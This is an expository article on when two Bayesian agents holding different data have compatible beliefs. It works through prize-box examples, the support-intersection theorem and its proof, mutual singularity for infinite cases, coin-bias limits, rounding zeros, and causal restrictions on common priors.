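# When Bayesian agents with different data reach incompatible beliefs

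## What it means for two agents' beliefs to be incompatible

A Bayesian agent holds beliefs as probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule when it receives data. Two such agents who see different data will usually end up with different probabilities, even if they started with the same ones and neither made a mistake. But some pairs of beliefs are incompatible, meaning that no true data could have led both agents to them from the same starting probabilities. These pairs are easy to identify when there are finitely many possibilities, but it is harder to say what follows when two real agents hold such beliefs.

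### Three boxes

A prize is in one of three boxes, a, b or c. Alice and Bob each start with the probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the boxes, in that order. Alice opens box c and Bob opens box a. Both find their box empty, and neither tells anyone.

The probabilities they start from are their prior. To update it, each needs a likelihood for every hypothesis, that is, the probability of what they saw if that hypothesis is true. Alice was going to open c wherever the prize was. She was therefore certain to find c empty if the prize is in a or b, and certain not to if it is in c, which makes her likelihoods 1, 1 and 0. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood for each box and divides by the total:

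P(box | data) = P(data | box) × P(box) / Σ P(data | box′) × P(box′), with the sum running over all the boxes.

Alice's products are 1/3, 1/3 and 0. Dividing each by their total, 2/3, gives her posterior probabilities, (1/2, 1/2, 0). Bob's likelihoods are 0, 1 and 1, so his posterior is (0, 1/2, 1/2).

This way of updating is called conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides it into two steps. The agent first sets the probability of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the others by a common factor so that they sum to 1, which preserves their ratios. Finding box c empty gives Alice no reason to prefer a or b, so she still thinks them equally likely. Often the data exclude no hypothesis but fit some better than others. The likelihoods then lie between 0 and 1, and conditioning changes the hypotheses' probabilities without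 reducing any to zero.

The support of a distribution is the set of possibilities to which it gives more than zero probability. Alice's support is {a, b} and Bob's is {b, c}, so only b is in both. For anyone who knew what both of them had seen, the likelihoods for boxes a, b and c would be 0, 1 and 0, and the posterior would be (0, 1, 0). Alice and Bob's combined data is therefore enough to show that the prize is in box b, although neither of them gives b more than an even chance.

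They also have a common prior, which takes more than agreeing on three thirds. A common prior is one distribution over the hypotheses and the data together. Here it gives 1/3 to each of three combinations:

- the prize is in a, Alice finds c empty and Bob finds the prize;
- the prize is in b and both find an empty box;
- the prize is in c, Alice finds the prize and Bob finds a empty.

The middle line describes what happened, and its probability is above zero, so the two observations can occur together. To see why the data belong in the prior, suppose that Bob never looked. Instead, a friend who knew where the prize was promised to name an empty box out of a and c, tossing a coin if both were empty, and then told him "not a". Bob's likelihoods are now 0, 1/2 and 1, and his posterior is (0, 1/3, 2/3). The words and the support are the same as before, but the probabilities are different. Two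 people with the same prior over the boxes could hear the same remark and reach different posteriors because they disagree about how the friend chose it.

### Three things people call disagreement

Alice assigns a probability of 1/2 to box a, and Bob assigns it 0. Different data are enough to explain this difference, and Alice and Bob will agree as soon as they talk.

Two agents' probabilities can also be very far apart. Suppose that nobody may open a box, but Alice and Bob each have a detector that beeps nine times in ten at the box with the prize and one time in ten at an empty one. Alice takes three readings at box a and hears three beeps. The likelihoods of this result are 0.729 if the prize is in a and 0.001 if it is in b or c, so she ends up more than 99% sure of a. Bob hears three beeps in three readings at box c and is just as sure of c. Each still counts every box as possible, and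 both sets of readings can be genuine, even though the two beliefs look contradictory. If the detectors err independently from one reading to the next, Alice and Bob will both hear three beeps about once in two thousand tries. Such a result is a good reason to check the detectors, but it does not prove that they are faulty.

If Alice has instead opened c and found it empty, while Bob reports that he opened c and saw the prize, then Alice holds (1/2, 1/2, 0) and Bob holds (0, 0, 1). Beliefs are incompatible in the strict sense only when, as here, no box is possible for both agents.

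| What happened | Alice | Bob | Possible for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each opened a different box and found it empty | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | b |
| Each heard three beeps at a different box | about (0.997, 0.001, 0.001) | about (0.001, 0.001, 0.997) | a, b, c |
| Alice found c empty, Bob reports the prize in c | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | none |

Comparing probabilities one box at a time can fail to show that two agents' beliefs are incompatible. Suppose a prize is in one of a thousand boxes, and Alice spreads her belief evenly over the first five hundred while Bob spreads his evenly over the rest. Their probabilities for any single box differ by only 0.002, but Alice is certain that the prize is in the first five hundred boxes and Bob is certain that it is not. In *Whose Knowledge?*, Mermin (2001) made this the criterion for a contradiction between two people, where one knows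 that something will certainly happen and the other knows that it certainly will not. If both give an outcome a probability strictly between 0 and 1, neither its occurrence nor its absence can refute either of them.

*Conditions for compatibility of quantum state assignments* (Caves, Fuchs and Schack, 2002) defines compatibility by what each party believes impossible. Beliefs are compatible if all parties consider at least one of the same alternatives possible. They are contradictory if every alternative is ruled out by at least one party, in which case checking the facts must prove at least one party wrong. The paper's example is a die seen from two sides. One observer sees a 4 on the north face and concludes that the top shows 1, 2, 5 or 6, since the face opposite a 4 is a 3. Another sees a 1 on the east face and concludes that the top shows 2, 3, 4 or 5. Their beliefs are compatible because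 both allow 2 and 5.

If the two onlookers compare notes, both will rule out everything except 2 and 5, but they may still disagree about how probable each is. Caves and colleagues call such beliefs concordant, meaning that their supports coincide. In *Agreement and Compatibility in Wigner's Friend Paradox*, Silva, Rizzuti and Duarte (2026) use "agreement" only for identical distributions. They attribute much of the apparent paradox in the Wigner's friend thought experiment to people demanding agreement where compatibility is enough. It is easy to make the same mistake about ordinary disagreements. Alice and Bob, with their half-opened boxes, do not agree, but their beliefs are compatible.

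### What a zero has to mean

Everything above assumes that an agent who gives something a probability of zero believes it cannot happen. Caves and colleagues point out that the usual argument for the rules of probability does not quite justify this assumption. Under that argument, an agent is consistent if no set of bets she regards as fair would lose her money in every case she thinks possible. Suppose Alice thinks the prize might be in c but gives c a probability of zero. She would then regard it as fair to give away a ticket that pays £1 if the prize is in c. She could lose money this way and could never gain any, but she would not lose in every case she thinks possible, so she still counts as consistent. A stricter rule, strong consistency, also forbids bets that can lose but never win. Under that rule, an agent gives a probability of zero to exactly those things she believes impossible.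 Caves and colleagues adopt it because otherwise one cannot tell from the probabilities alone whether two people's beliefs clash.

In *How much state assignments can differ*, Brun, Finkelstein and Mermin raise an opposite worry about their own criterion, that nobody is ever entitled to assign a probability of zero. Alice might have misread the label, or the box might have a false bottom. If she leaves one chance in a million for c, her support is all three boxes, and if everybody is this careful, every pair of agents meets the criterion. Brun and colleagues reply that quantum theory does strictly forbid some outcomes under ideal conditions. That is a fair reply in physics, but it is little help in judging two doctors or two forecasters, whose zeros are mostly very small numbers rounded down. Such agents share a possibility too easily for that to settle much, so judging their compatibility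 depends mostly on how improbable the gap between their beliefs is.

The agents' information must also be accurate and reliable, according to Brun's shorter paper, also called *How much state assignments can differ*. It is accurate if the agents observed and recorded things properly and nobody lied to them. It is reliable if nothing has since happened, unknown to them, to make it false. For Alice, this means that c really was empty and that nobody has moved the prize since she looked. In an example from Caves and colleagues, a third onlooker contradicts the two who saw the die. He may have misread it from across the room, which would make his information inaccurate, or somebody may have thrown the die again after the others looked, which would make theirs unreliable.

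### Two views of where differences come from

Bayesians disagree about where priors come from, and the disagreement changes what the question of compatibility is about.

Objective Bayesians hold that an agent's information determines what it ought to believe. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) called it the most elementary requirement of consistency that two people with the same relevant prior information assign the same prior. One of his methods for finding that prior is maximum entropy, which means choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known. With three boxes and no other information, each box gets a probability of 1/3.

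Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior. Alice and Bob may both start by giving each box a probability of one third, but Bob may equally start with a hunch about box c. Jaynes reports, with evident disapproval, that the statistician Leonard Savage's school held as one of its basic tenets that people with the same information may reasonably assign different priors.

The objective view is easy to accept for three boxes but harder to accept in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the standard difficulty with a square whose side is between 1 and 4 cm. Spreading belief evenly over the length gives a 1/3 chance that the side is under 2 cm. Spreading it evenly over the area, which runs from 1 to 16 square centimetres, gives a 3/15 chance of the same event. An approach that Jaynes helped to develop, which looks for symmetries under a change of units, gives 1/2. Objective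 Bayesians can answer that at least one of the even spreads rests on a mistaken judgment about what the evidence leaves open. That may be right, but then two careful people could disagree about the prior while both believing that only one prior is correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes objective Bayesianism from the claim that every possible body of evidence permits exactly one set of beliefs, and it lists Jaynes among those not committed to that claim. In his 1968 paper, he looks for a unique prior only where the information is testable, meaning one can check whether a proposed distribution fits it. The argument about compatibility uses the stronger claim of uniqueness, at least for the case in hand. It assumes that both agents start from a single correct prior over the question and the data.

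Given that assumption, different beliefs must come from different data, and whether they are compatible depends on how they could have arisen. Leifer and Spekkens (2011), in *A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states*, call two distributions compatible if there could be a common prior and two pieces of data, able to occur together, such that conditioning the prior on each piece gives one of the distributions. Alice's and Bob's beliefs are compatible because the story of the boxes supplies such a prior and such data.

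A subjective Bayesian cannot use this definition in general, because the agents may never have had a common prior. On this view, Leifer and Spekkens call two distributions compatible if some future experiment, with likelihoods that both agents accept, has at least one outcome that would make their probabilities identical. Alice's and Bob's distributions are compatible because they could open box b and, if the prize is there, both would update to (0, 1, 0).

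The definition of compatibility requires only one outcome that both agents consider possible. Here that outcome is box b, so if Alice and Bob both see that b is empty, Alice becomes certain of a, Bob becomes certain of c, and their beliefs become incompatible. This cannot happen if they formed their current beliefs by finding c and a empty, respectively, because the prize must then be in b. But if (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2) are simply the priors they chose, b may be empty, and each of them should assign that probability 1/2.

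Incompatible agents have no such experiment available. Conditioning multiplies prior probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero. If Alice has ruled out c and Bob has ruled out a and b, no further data will change that. Both definitions therefore lead to the same check, which is whether some possibility remains that neither agent has ruled out. Leifer and Spekkens prove this for each definition. The two views differ on what a failed check means. If the agents had a common prior and updated correctly, at least one of them has learned something false or out of date. Without a common prior, the data may be sound and the agents may simply have started with conflicting convictions. One of them will then have to give up a conviction for reasons that conditioning does not supply.

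### Where the criterion comes from

The criterion grew out of an argument about quantum mechanics. John Bell had objected to physicists stating the theory in terms of "information", and asked whose information they meant. Rudolf Peierls answered in 1991 that the density matrix, the quantum counterpart of a probability distribution, represents what somebody knows about a system. He said that two people's density matrices may differ, but they must commute (the order of multiplication must not matter) and their product must not be zero. Mermin published a counterexample to the first condition, which he owed to Christopher Fuchs, and showed that the second still holds. He left open whether anything more was needed. Brun and colleagues answered that question for systems of finite dimension by showing that the density matrices' supports must have a state in common. Caves and colleagues reached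 the same criterion from beliefs alone, without appealing to a real state of affairs. Leifer and Spekkens found both arguments too dependent on lists of plausible-sounding requirements, and instead derived the criterion from conditioning, for both ordinary probability and quantum theory.

Ordinary probability distributions over the boxes always commute, so Peierls's second condition is the only test needed. Two distributions are compatible if their product is not zero everywhere. For example, multiplying (1/2, 1/2, 0) by (0, 1/2, 1/2) box by box gives (0, 1/4, 0). These two are compatible because both give box b a positive probability.

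### The order of the checks

The simplest first check on a disagreement is whether any possibility has positive probability for every agent. If one does, the next step is to trace how the data reached each agent, since some arrangements could never have produced the pair of beliefs in question. After that, one can measure the gap between the beliefs and ask how often agents with a common prior would end up that far apart. Three or more agents need checking together as well as in pairs. If the agents have the same data and still differ, the cause must lie in their priors or their likelihoods, and knowing which helps in bringing them to agreement. Separate copies of one AI system, which start from the same trained weights, seem to be the closest practical example of agents with a common prior. Whether the checks apply to them may depend on whether the copies have only read different inputs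 or have also been trained further on different data.

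## Checking whether two agents could both have learned only true things

Alice's beliefs (1/2, 1/2, 0) and Bob's beliefs (0, 1/2, 1/2) are compatible because both leave box b possible. The support-intersection test checks for such a shared possibility. Its proof is short and worth following because, if the test fails, any of the proof's assumptions could be false.

### The two definitions and the theorem

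Let Q₁(y) and Q₂(y) be the probabilities that Alice and Bob, respectively, give to possibility y, and assume for now that there are finitely many possibilities. In symbols, the two definitions from Leifer and Spekkens are as follows.

- Reachable from one prior in the past: some distribution P(y, x₁, x₂) over the possibilities and two pieces of data has P(y | x₁) = Q₁(y) and P(y | x₂) = Q₂(y) for every y, and P(x₁, x₂) is above zero.
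- Able to agree in the future: some experiment has likelihoods P(x | y) that both agents accept, and an outcome x that both consider possible, such that conditioning on x turns Q₁ and Q₂ into the same distribution.

The theorem is that each definition holds exactly when the supports of Q₁ and Q₂ intersect.

Without the requirement that P(x₁, x₂) be above zero, the first definition would exclude nothing. A reliable message "it is in a" would make Alice certain of a, and a reliable message "it is in c" would make Bob certain of c. Each message is possible under the prior of one third per box, but they can never both arrive, so P(x₁, x₂) is zero and the requirement excludes this pair.

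### Why agents with no shared possibility fail

The proof uses the lemma that conditioning never adds to the support. If the prior gives y zero probability, then P(y, x) is also zero for any data x, because y and x together cannot be more probable than y alone. So P(y | x) = P(y, x) / P(x) is zero too. This division requires P(x) > 0, which will matter when there are infinitely many possibilities.

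If Alice and Bob meet the first definition, a third person could learn both x₁ and x₂. Brun and colleagues call this person Zeno. His probabilities P(y | x₁, x₂) exist because the two pieces of data can occur together. Conditioning Alice's beliefs on Bob's data gives Zeno's beliefs, so by the lemma his support lies inside Alice's. Conditioning Bob's beliefs on Alice's data gives the same beliefs, so Zeno's support lies inside Bob's too. Since Zeno's probabilities sum to 1, he must consider at least one value of y possible, and Alice and Bob both consider that value possible.

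Almost the same argument works for the second definition. If an experiment brings Alice and Bob to the same distribution, then by the lemma, the support of that distribution lies inside the support of each agent's earlier distribution. Their supports must therefore have intersected before the experiment.

### Why one shared possibility is enough

For the other direction, someone has to produce a prior and data that lead to the two given distributions. Leifer and Spekkens do this by splitting each belief into a part that the agents share and a remainder. The simplest split uses one possibility y* that both supports contain. Let Q₀ be certainty that y* is true, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that Alice and Bob give it. Then

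Q₁ = p₁Q₀ + (1 − p₁)Q₁′ and Q₂ = p₂Q₀ + (1 − p₂)Q₂′,

where Q₁′ and Q₂′ are what each agent would believe on learning that y* is false. (If an agent is already certain of y*, the remainder has weight zero and can be anything.)

Alice and Bob each see one of two independent binary digits. Alice's is 0 with probability p₂, and Bob's is 0 with probability p₁. If both digits are 0, the truth follows Q₀. If only Alice's is 0, it follows Q₁′, and if only Bob's is 0, it follows Q₂′. If both are 1, it can follow any distribution. When Alice sees a 0, she assigns probability p₁ to Bob's digit also being 0, so her beliefs become p₁Q₀ + (1 − p₁)Q₁′, which is Q₁. By the same calculation, Bob's beliefs become Q₂ when he sees a 0. Both see a 0 with probability p₁p₂, which is above zero.

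For the boxes, y* is b, and p₁ and p₂ are both 1/2.

| Alice's digit | Bob's digit | Probability | Probabilities of a, b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

The first two rows average to Alice's beliefs, (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the first and third average to Bob's, (0, 1/2, 1/2). All four rows average to the prior they started from, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This story therefore produces the same beliefs without anyone opening a box.

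A shorter construction starts from the prior. Choose any prior P that gives every possibility a positive probability, and let agent j receive data x_j with the likelihood

P(x_j | y) = c_j Q_j(y) / P(y).

The constant c_j only has to be positive and small enough that no likelihood exceeds 1. Let the two pieces of data also be conditionally independent given y, meaning that once y is fixed, one piece tells nothing about the other. Three lines of algebra verify the construction:

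P(x_j) = Σ P(y) × c_j Q_j(y) / P(y) = c_j

P(y | x_j) = P(y) × [c_j Q_j(y) / P(y)] / c_j = Q_j(y)

P(x₁, x₂) = c₁c₂ Σ Q₁(y)Q₂(y) / P(y)

The sums run over all y. The second line shows that each agent reaches the required belief. The sum in the third line is positive exactly when some y has positive probability under both Q₁ and Q₂, so the data can occur together exactly when the supports intersect.

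With a prior of one third for each box, c₁ can be at most 2/3, and Alice's likelihoods are then 1, 1 and 0. Bob's are 0, 1 and 1. These match the original story, in which Alice opens c and Bob opens a. The probability that both find an empty box is (2/3)(2/3) × (1/4)/(1/3) = 1/3, as it should be. Halving c₁ leaves Alice's posterior unchanged but halves her likelihoods to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, as if she learned whether c was empty only when a coin landed heads.

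The prior could also have been (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Alice's likelihoods would then need to be 1/2, 1 and 0 to reach (1/2, 1/2, 0), while Bob's could stay the same. So we cannot infer the prior from two beliefs that pass the test, because any prior with full support could have led to them. Both constructions also let us choose how the data depend on the truth, but the causal structure of a real case may limit that choice and allow fewer pairs of beliefs.

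An experiment that reveals whether y* is true is enough for the second definition, as opening box b was for Alice and Bob. Agents can sometimes agree without becoming certain, but only if the outcome leaves possibilities for which the ratio Q₁(y)/Q₂(y) is the same. This is because a shared likelihood multiplies both agents' probabilities for y by the same number, so updating changes the ratio by the same factor for every remaining y. Suppose Alice's probabilities for (a, b, c) are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Bob's are (0.25, 0.15, 0.6). Alice's probability is twice Bob's for both a and b, so learning that c is empty takes both of them to (0.625, 0.375, 0).

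The experiment must also concern the original question. In an example from Leifer and Spekkens, one person is sure that a hidden coin landed heads and another is sure it landed tails. If somebody flips the coin again and shows them the result, they will agree about how it lies now but still disagree about the first flip. Leifer and Spekkens use this example to object to one of the weaker quantum criteria from Caves and colleagues, which counts agreement reached after a measurement that disturbs the system.

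### What a failed test shows

Suppose Alice assigns the three boxes probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0) and Bob assigns them (0, 0, 1), so no box is possible according to both. The proof relied on four assumptions: they had the same prior, agreed on the likelihoods, received true data and conditioned correctly. At least one of these must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the two distributions.

Different likelihoods are the easiest of these causes to miss, because both agents may have heard the evidence correctly. Suppose a friend who knows where the prize is tells both Alice and Bob "not a". Bob thinks the friend always tells the truth, and Alice thinks he always lies. They start with the same prior over the boxes, but Bob ends up with probabilities (0, 1/2, 1/2) for a, b and c, and Alice with (1, 0, 0). In other cases, Bob may have ruled out a and b before seeing any evidence or misread a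 label, or Alice may have found c empty and crossed out b by mistake.

The quickest way to narrow this down is to check who excluded each possibility and why. In the example, Bob excluded a and b because he saw the prize in c, and Alice excluded c because she saw nothing there. The dispute therefore depends on two observations of the same box, and a third may settle it. If Alice says instead that she never expected the prize to be in c, her zero probability for c does not come from data. Brun and colleagues say that their criterion need not hold for guesses.

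For agents who never had a common prior, Leifer and Spekkens treat the test as a check on whether collecting more data is worthwhile, and failure means it is not.

### What a pass leaves open

The beliefs (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) pass the test, as the two opposite runs of three beeps did. Two agents with a prior of (1/2, 1/2) will reach these beliefs if each reads an independent instrument that is right 99 times in 100, and the first instrument points to the first possibility while the second points to the other. The probability of this is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1 in 100, but the test doesn't take into account how small it is.

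On a yes-or-no question, two agents fail the test only if one is certain of "yes" and the other is certain of "no". *Effective state as compatibility between agents* (Duarte, 2019) notes that any two opinions strictly between 0 and 1 are compatible. It also states the converse, that compatible opinions must lie strictly between 0 and 1, but this is too strict. If Alice is certain of "yes" and Bob is at 50%, they pass because both consider "yes" possible. The paper's next result, that the uniform distribution is compatible with every other, covers this case.

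Brun, Hsieh and Perry (2018), in *Compatibility of state assignments and pooling of information*, call the criterion all-or-nothing, because any probability above zero, however small, is enough to pass. They also give a more troubling example, in which two agents pass although their information is contradictory. In a version with ordinary probabilities, a quantity is either +1 or −1. Alice learns that its mean is 0.5 and so gives +1 a probability of 0.75. Bob learns that its mean is −0.5 and so gives +1 a probability of 0.25. Their supports coincide, but the two statements about the mean cannot both be true, and someone has to ask Alice and Bob what they were told to find this out. The theorem does not apply here, because a statement about a mean constrains the probabilities themselves and is not an observation the agents can condition on.

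Beliefs based on ordinary observations can also pass when one of the observations is false, because a pass means only that both agents *could* have learned nothing false. Suppose the prize is in a. Alice opens c and finds it empty. Bob opens b and finds it empty too, but misreads its label as a. Their beliefs are (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), as before. If they share their observations, both will wrongly become certain that the prize is in b.

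### Infinitely many possibilities

The test must change when there are infinitely many possibilities. If Alice's belief about tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve, every exact temperature has probability zero, so her support, taken point by point, is empty. Checking intervals instead of points does not solve the problem. Suppose the question is about a number between 0 and 1. Alice gives some probability to every fraction and none to anything else, while Bob spreads his probability evenly over the range. Both give every interval a positive probability, yet Alice is certain that the number is a fraction, and Bob is certain that it is not, because the fractions have a total length of zero.

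Mutual singularity replaces disjoint supports. Two distributions are mutually singular when some event has probability one under the first and zero under the second. On a finite set, this happens exactly when their supports are disjoint.

Leifer and Spekkens state the classical criterion for finite sets, and the version for infinite sets follows from their first definition. In that version, two agents with the same prior could have reached Q₁ and Q₂ from data that can occur together with positive probability exactly when Q₁ and Q₂ are not mutually singular.

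Suppose first that Q₁ and Q₂ are mutually singular, so that some event E has Q₁(E) = 1 and Q₂(E) = 0. If Alice reached Q₁ by conditioning on x₁, the probability of getting x₁ with E false is zero. If Bob reached Q₂ by conditioning on x₂, the probability of getting x₂ with E true is zero. Whenever both pieces of data occur, E is either true or false, so

P(x₁, x₂) ≤ P(x₁, E false) + P(x₂, E true) = 0.

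The data therefore cannot occur together.

Conversely, if Alice's distribution Q₁ and Bob's distribution Q₂ are not mutually singular, data leading to both can occur together. As *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) sets out, a distribution Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Q then has a density, a non-negative function whose integral over any event, weighted by P, gives the event's probability under Q. Take the average P = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 as the prior. Both distributions are absolutely continuous with respect to P, and their densities q₁ and q₂ sum to 2. Neither density exceeds 2, so q_j(y)/2 can be the likelihood of data x_j. Let the two pieces of data be conditionally independent given y. Each piece then has probability 1/2, conditioning on x_j gives Q_j, and the probability of getting both is the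 integral of q₁q₂/4, weighted by P. If that integral were zero, q₂ would be zero almost everywhere that q₁ is positive. The event "q₁ is positive" would then have probability one for Alice and zero for Bob, so their distributions would be mutually singular.

For the boxes, this method gives a prior of (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and likelihoods of (1, 1/2, 0) for Alice. Multiplying them gives (1/4, 1/4, 0), which rescales to a posterior of (1/2, 1/2, 0).

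All this assumes that the data have positive probability, but an exact measurement of a continuous quantity typically has probability zero. Suppose Alice and Bob both start with a uniform distribution for an unknown number between 0 and 1. Alice measures the number as exactly 0.7, and Bob learns only that it is below 0.8. Both have learned something true, but their beliefs are mutually singular because Alice is certain the number is 0.7 and Bob gives that value probability zero. The lemma fails here because 0.7 also had probability zero for Alice before she measured it.

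*A Remark on the Assumptions of Bayes' Theorem* (2011) lists equivalent conditions under which every posterior is absolutely continuous with respect to the prior. These conditions exclude exact observation, but they always hold if the data, or the quantity itself, can take only finitely many values. An instrument with a digital display meets them, so this kind of false alarm arises in idealised models, where it can still mislead someone who applies the test.

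### Where the two definitions come apart

On a finite set, agents who could have had a common past can always reach a common future. On an infinite set this is no longer so, as another derivation shows. Let Alice's belief about the temperature be the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and let Bob's be N(1,1). Neither rules out anything that the other expects, so they pass the first definition. The ratio of their densities is

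exp(−y²/2) / exp(−(y − 1)²/2) = exp(1/2 − y).

An outcome would make the two agents agree only if this ratio were the same at every temperature the outcome leaves possible. Because the ratio falls steadily as y rises, the outcome would have to leave a single temperature, which has probability zero. So no outcome to which they give positive probability can make their beliefs identical.

The two agents' beliefs can still become arbitrarily close. Suppose both learn that the temperature lies in some interval of width h. The ratio of their densities varies by a factor of at most e^h within that interval, so after both have updated, their densities differ by no more than that factor. The total variation distance, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines as the largest difference between their probabilities for any event, is then at most (e^h − 1)/2. For an interval a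 hundredth of a degree wide, this bound is about 0.005.

The same idea repairs the second definition. If the definition requires only that, for any chosen distance, some outcome brings the agents within that distance of each other, it again agrees with the first. When two distributions are not mutually singular, we can sort the possibilities into narrow bands by the ratio of the densities, and at least one band will have positive probability for both agents. Learning that the truth lies in that band brings them close together. When the distributions are mutually singular, some event has probability one for one agent and zero for the other. No shared observation changes those probabilities, so the distance between the agents stays at 1.

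The choice of prior also matters more than it did for the boxes, because not every prior with a positive density will work. Data with probability c can multiply an event's probability by at most 1/c. The ratio of Alice's density to Bob's, exp(1/2 − y), grows without limit towards low temperatures, so no data of positive probability could have taken Alice from Bob's N(1,1) to her own N(0,1). The average of the two distributions would work as a common prior.

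### Two coins

Whether two agents pass can also depend on how much of the future the question covers. Alice and Bob both treat the tosses of a coin as independent, but Alice is certain that the probability of heads is 0.5 on every toss, and Bob is certain that it is 0.6. Over the next ten tosses, or the next million, both give every sequence of heads and tails a positive probability, so their supports coincide and they pass.

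Alice and Bob fail the check when the question is about the infinite sequence of tosses. By the law of large numbers, Alice is certain that the proportion of heads will settle at 0.5, and Bob is certain that it will settle at 0.6. Their beliefs are therefore mutually singular, because the event that it settles at 0.5 has probability one for Alice and zero for Bob. They also fail if the question is only which bias the coin has.

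Two agents can pass this check for every finite number of tosses and still fail it in the limit. To measure how much Alice's and Bob's predictions overlap, we take the square root of the product of their probabilities for each possible sequence of n tosses, then add up the results. The total is 1 if their predictions are identical and 0 if they share no possibility. If Alice gives heads a probability of 0.5 and Bob gives it 0.6, the total for one toss is √(0.5 × 0.6) + √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.995. Because the tosses are independent, the total for n tosses is this number to the power n, which is about 0.60 for a hundred tosses and 0.006 for a thousand. It stays above 0 for every finite n but approaches 0 as n grows.

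Agents can fail this check even if they expect the same long-run proportion. Suppose Bob thinks the coin is wearing towards fairness, with a probability of heads of 0.5 + 0.1/√n on toss n. He then agrees with Alice that the proportion will settle at 0.5. For a small difference d between their probabilities, the overlap on one toss is about 1 − d²/2, and by Kakutani's theorem on infinite products, the agents fail exactly when the squared differences add up to infinity. The squared difference on toss n is 0.01/n, and these add up to infinity, so Alice and Bob fail. If Bob's probability were 0.5 + 0.1/n, the squared differences would have a finite sum and they would pass.

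In the original example, Alice and Bob will not come to agree by watching the tosses together. After a million tosses, Alice still predicts heads with probability 0.5 and Bob with probability 0.6, because each assigns zero probability to every other bias. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that, for infinite sequences of zeros and ones, absolute continuity is essentially necessary for one opinion to merge with another as data accumulate.

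### Zeros in practice

Real agents seldom report exact probabilities. If Alice reports 60%, 40% and 0% and Bob reports 0%, 0% and 100%, they fail the test as written. But in whole percentages 0% can stand for anything below half a per cent, and they would pass if any one of those zeros were really a tiny positive number. Before taking a failure seriously, one should ask Alice what she would think if somebody opened c in front of her and the prize was inside. If she would accept that it was there, her zero is a small number rounded down, but if she would look for a trick, her zero may be exact.

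Computers can also round small probabilities to zero. Suppose the detector from the earlier example, which beeps one time in ten at an empty box, beeps 400 times in a row at box a. If the prize is in b, the likelihood of this result is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A standard double-precision variable can't hold a positive number smaller than about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so a program that multiplies the likelihoods will store zero, and multiplying by later likelihoods will leave it at zero. Programmers avoid the problem by adding the logarithms of the likelihoods instead.

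Many Bayesians advise assigning a probability of zero only to what logic rules out. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. Suppose someone gives this one chance in a million, and each sample the astronauts bring back is a hundred times more probable if the idea is true than if it is false. If the samples are independent, three bring the odds to about even, and five bring them to about ten thousand to one in favour. Someone who started at zero would stay at zero however many samples arrived.

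The rule is harder to follow than it looks, because conditioning creates zeros. When Alice conditions on finding c empty, she treats the observation as certain, so her probability for c drops to zero whatever her prior was. One remedy is to allow for mistakes in the likelihoods. If Alice would overlook the prize 4% of the time, her likelihoods are 1, 1 and 0.04, and she ends up at about (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). Another is Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who held that nobody knows any fact for certain. Alice decides directly how far the observation should lower her probability for c, say to 0.02, and then rescales the other probabilities so that all three sum to 1.

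Nobody can give every value on a continuous scale a positive probability, because at most countably many values can have one. Suppose Alice is still certain that her coin has a bias of 0.5, and Bob tries to keep an open mind by spreading his belief evenly over every bias from 0 to 1. Bob then gives a bias of exactly 0.5 a probability of zero, so his beliefs about the infinite sequence are mutually singular with Alice's. If he instead puts 1% on exactly 0.5 and spreads the other 99% evenly, their beliefs are no longer mutually singular, and they pass the check.

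## Tracing how the data reached each agent

Suppose Bob's only information about the boxes is what Alice told him after she opened c. He then has no grounds for ruling out a, since Alice has not ruled it out. Alice's beliefs (1/2, 1/2, 0) and Bob's beliefs (0, 1/2, 1/2) pass the support-intersection test, but they could not have arisen in this way.

Leifer and Spekkens qualify their theorem in this way. Intersecting supports are necessary for compatibility however the data reached the agents, but they are sufficient only if we can choose any joint distribution for the answer and the two pieces of data. In a real case, the causal structure (which of these variables influence which) may limit that choice.

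Agents apply Bayes' rule in the same way whether the data cause the answer, result from it or merely vary with it. The causal structure matters because it makes some common priors implausible. For example, two events with a common cause and no other connection should be independent once the cause is fixed, so a prior that leaves them correlated misdescribes the situation.

Anyone who knows how the data travelled can therefore apply a stricter test. In what follows, Y is the answer, x₁ is what Alice learned, x₂ is what Bob learned, and both agree on the causal structure. (If they disagree about it, even the same data can leave them apart.)

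### One agent's data are irrelevant

Suppose Alice opens c while Bob reads the football results. The results do not influence the boxes or Alice's search, nothing influences them in return, and they share no cause. The common prior then splits into two factors:

P(Y, X₁, X₂) = P(Y, X₁) × P(X₂).

When Bob conditions on x₂, the second factor cancels, so his posterior is the prior P(Y). Alice conditioned the same prior, and conditioning cannot give positive probability to a box that had none, so every box that is possible for her is also possible for Bob.

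If nobody knows the prior, the only restriction is that Alice's support must lie inside Bob's. Given any two such distributions, we can take Bob's as the prior and give Alice data with the likelihood cQ₁(y)/Q₂(y), where c is small enough to keep every likelihood below 1. If the prior is known, Bob's probabilities must equal it exactly. If he started with a probability of one third for each box, read the football results and now reports (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), he has either learned something else or miscalculated.

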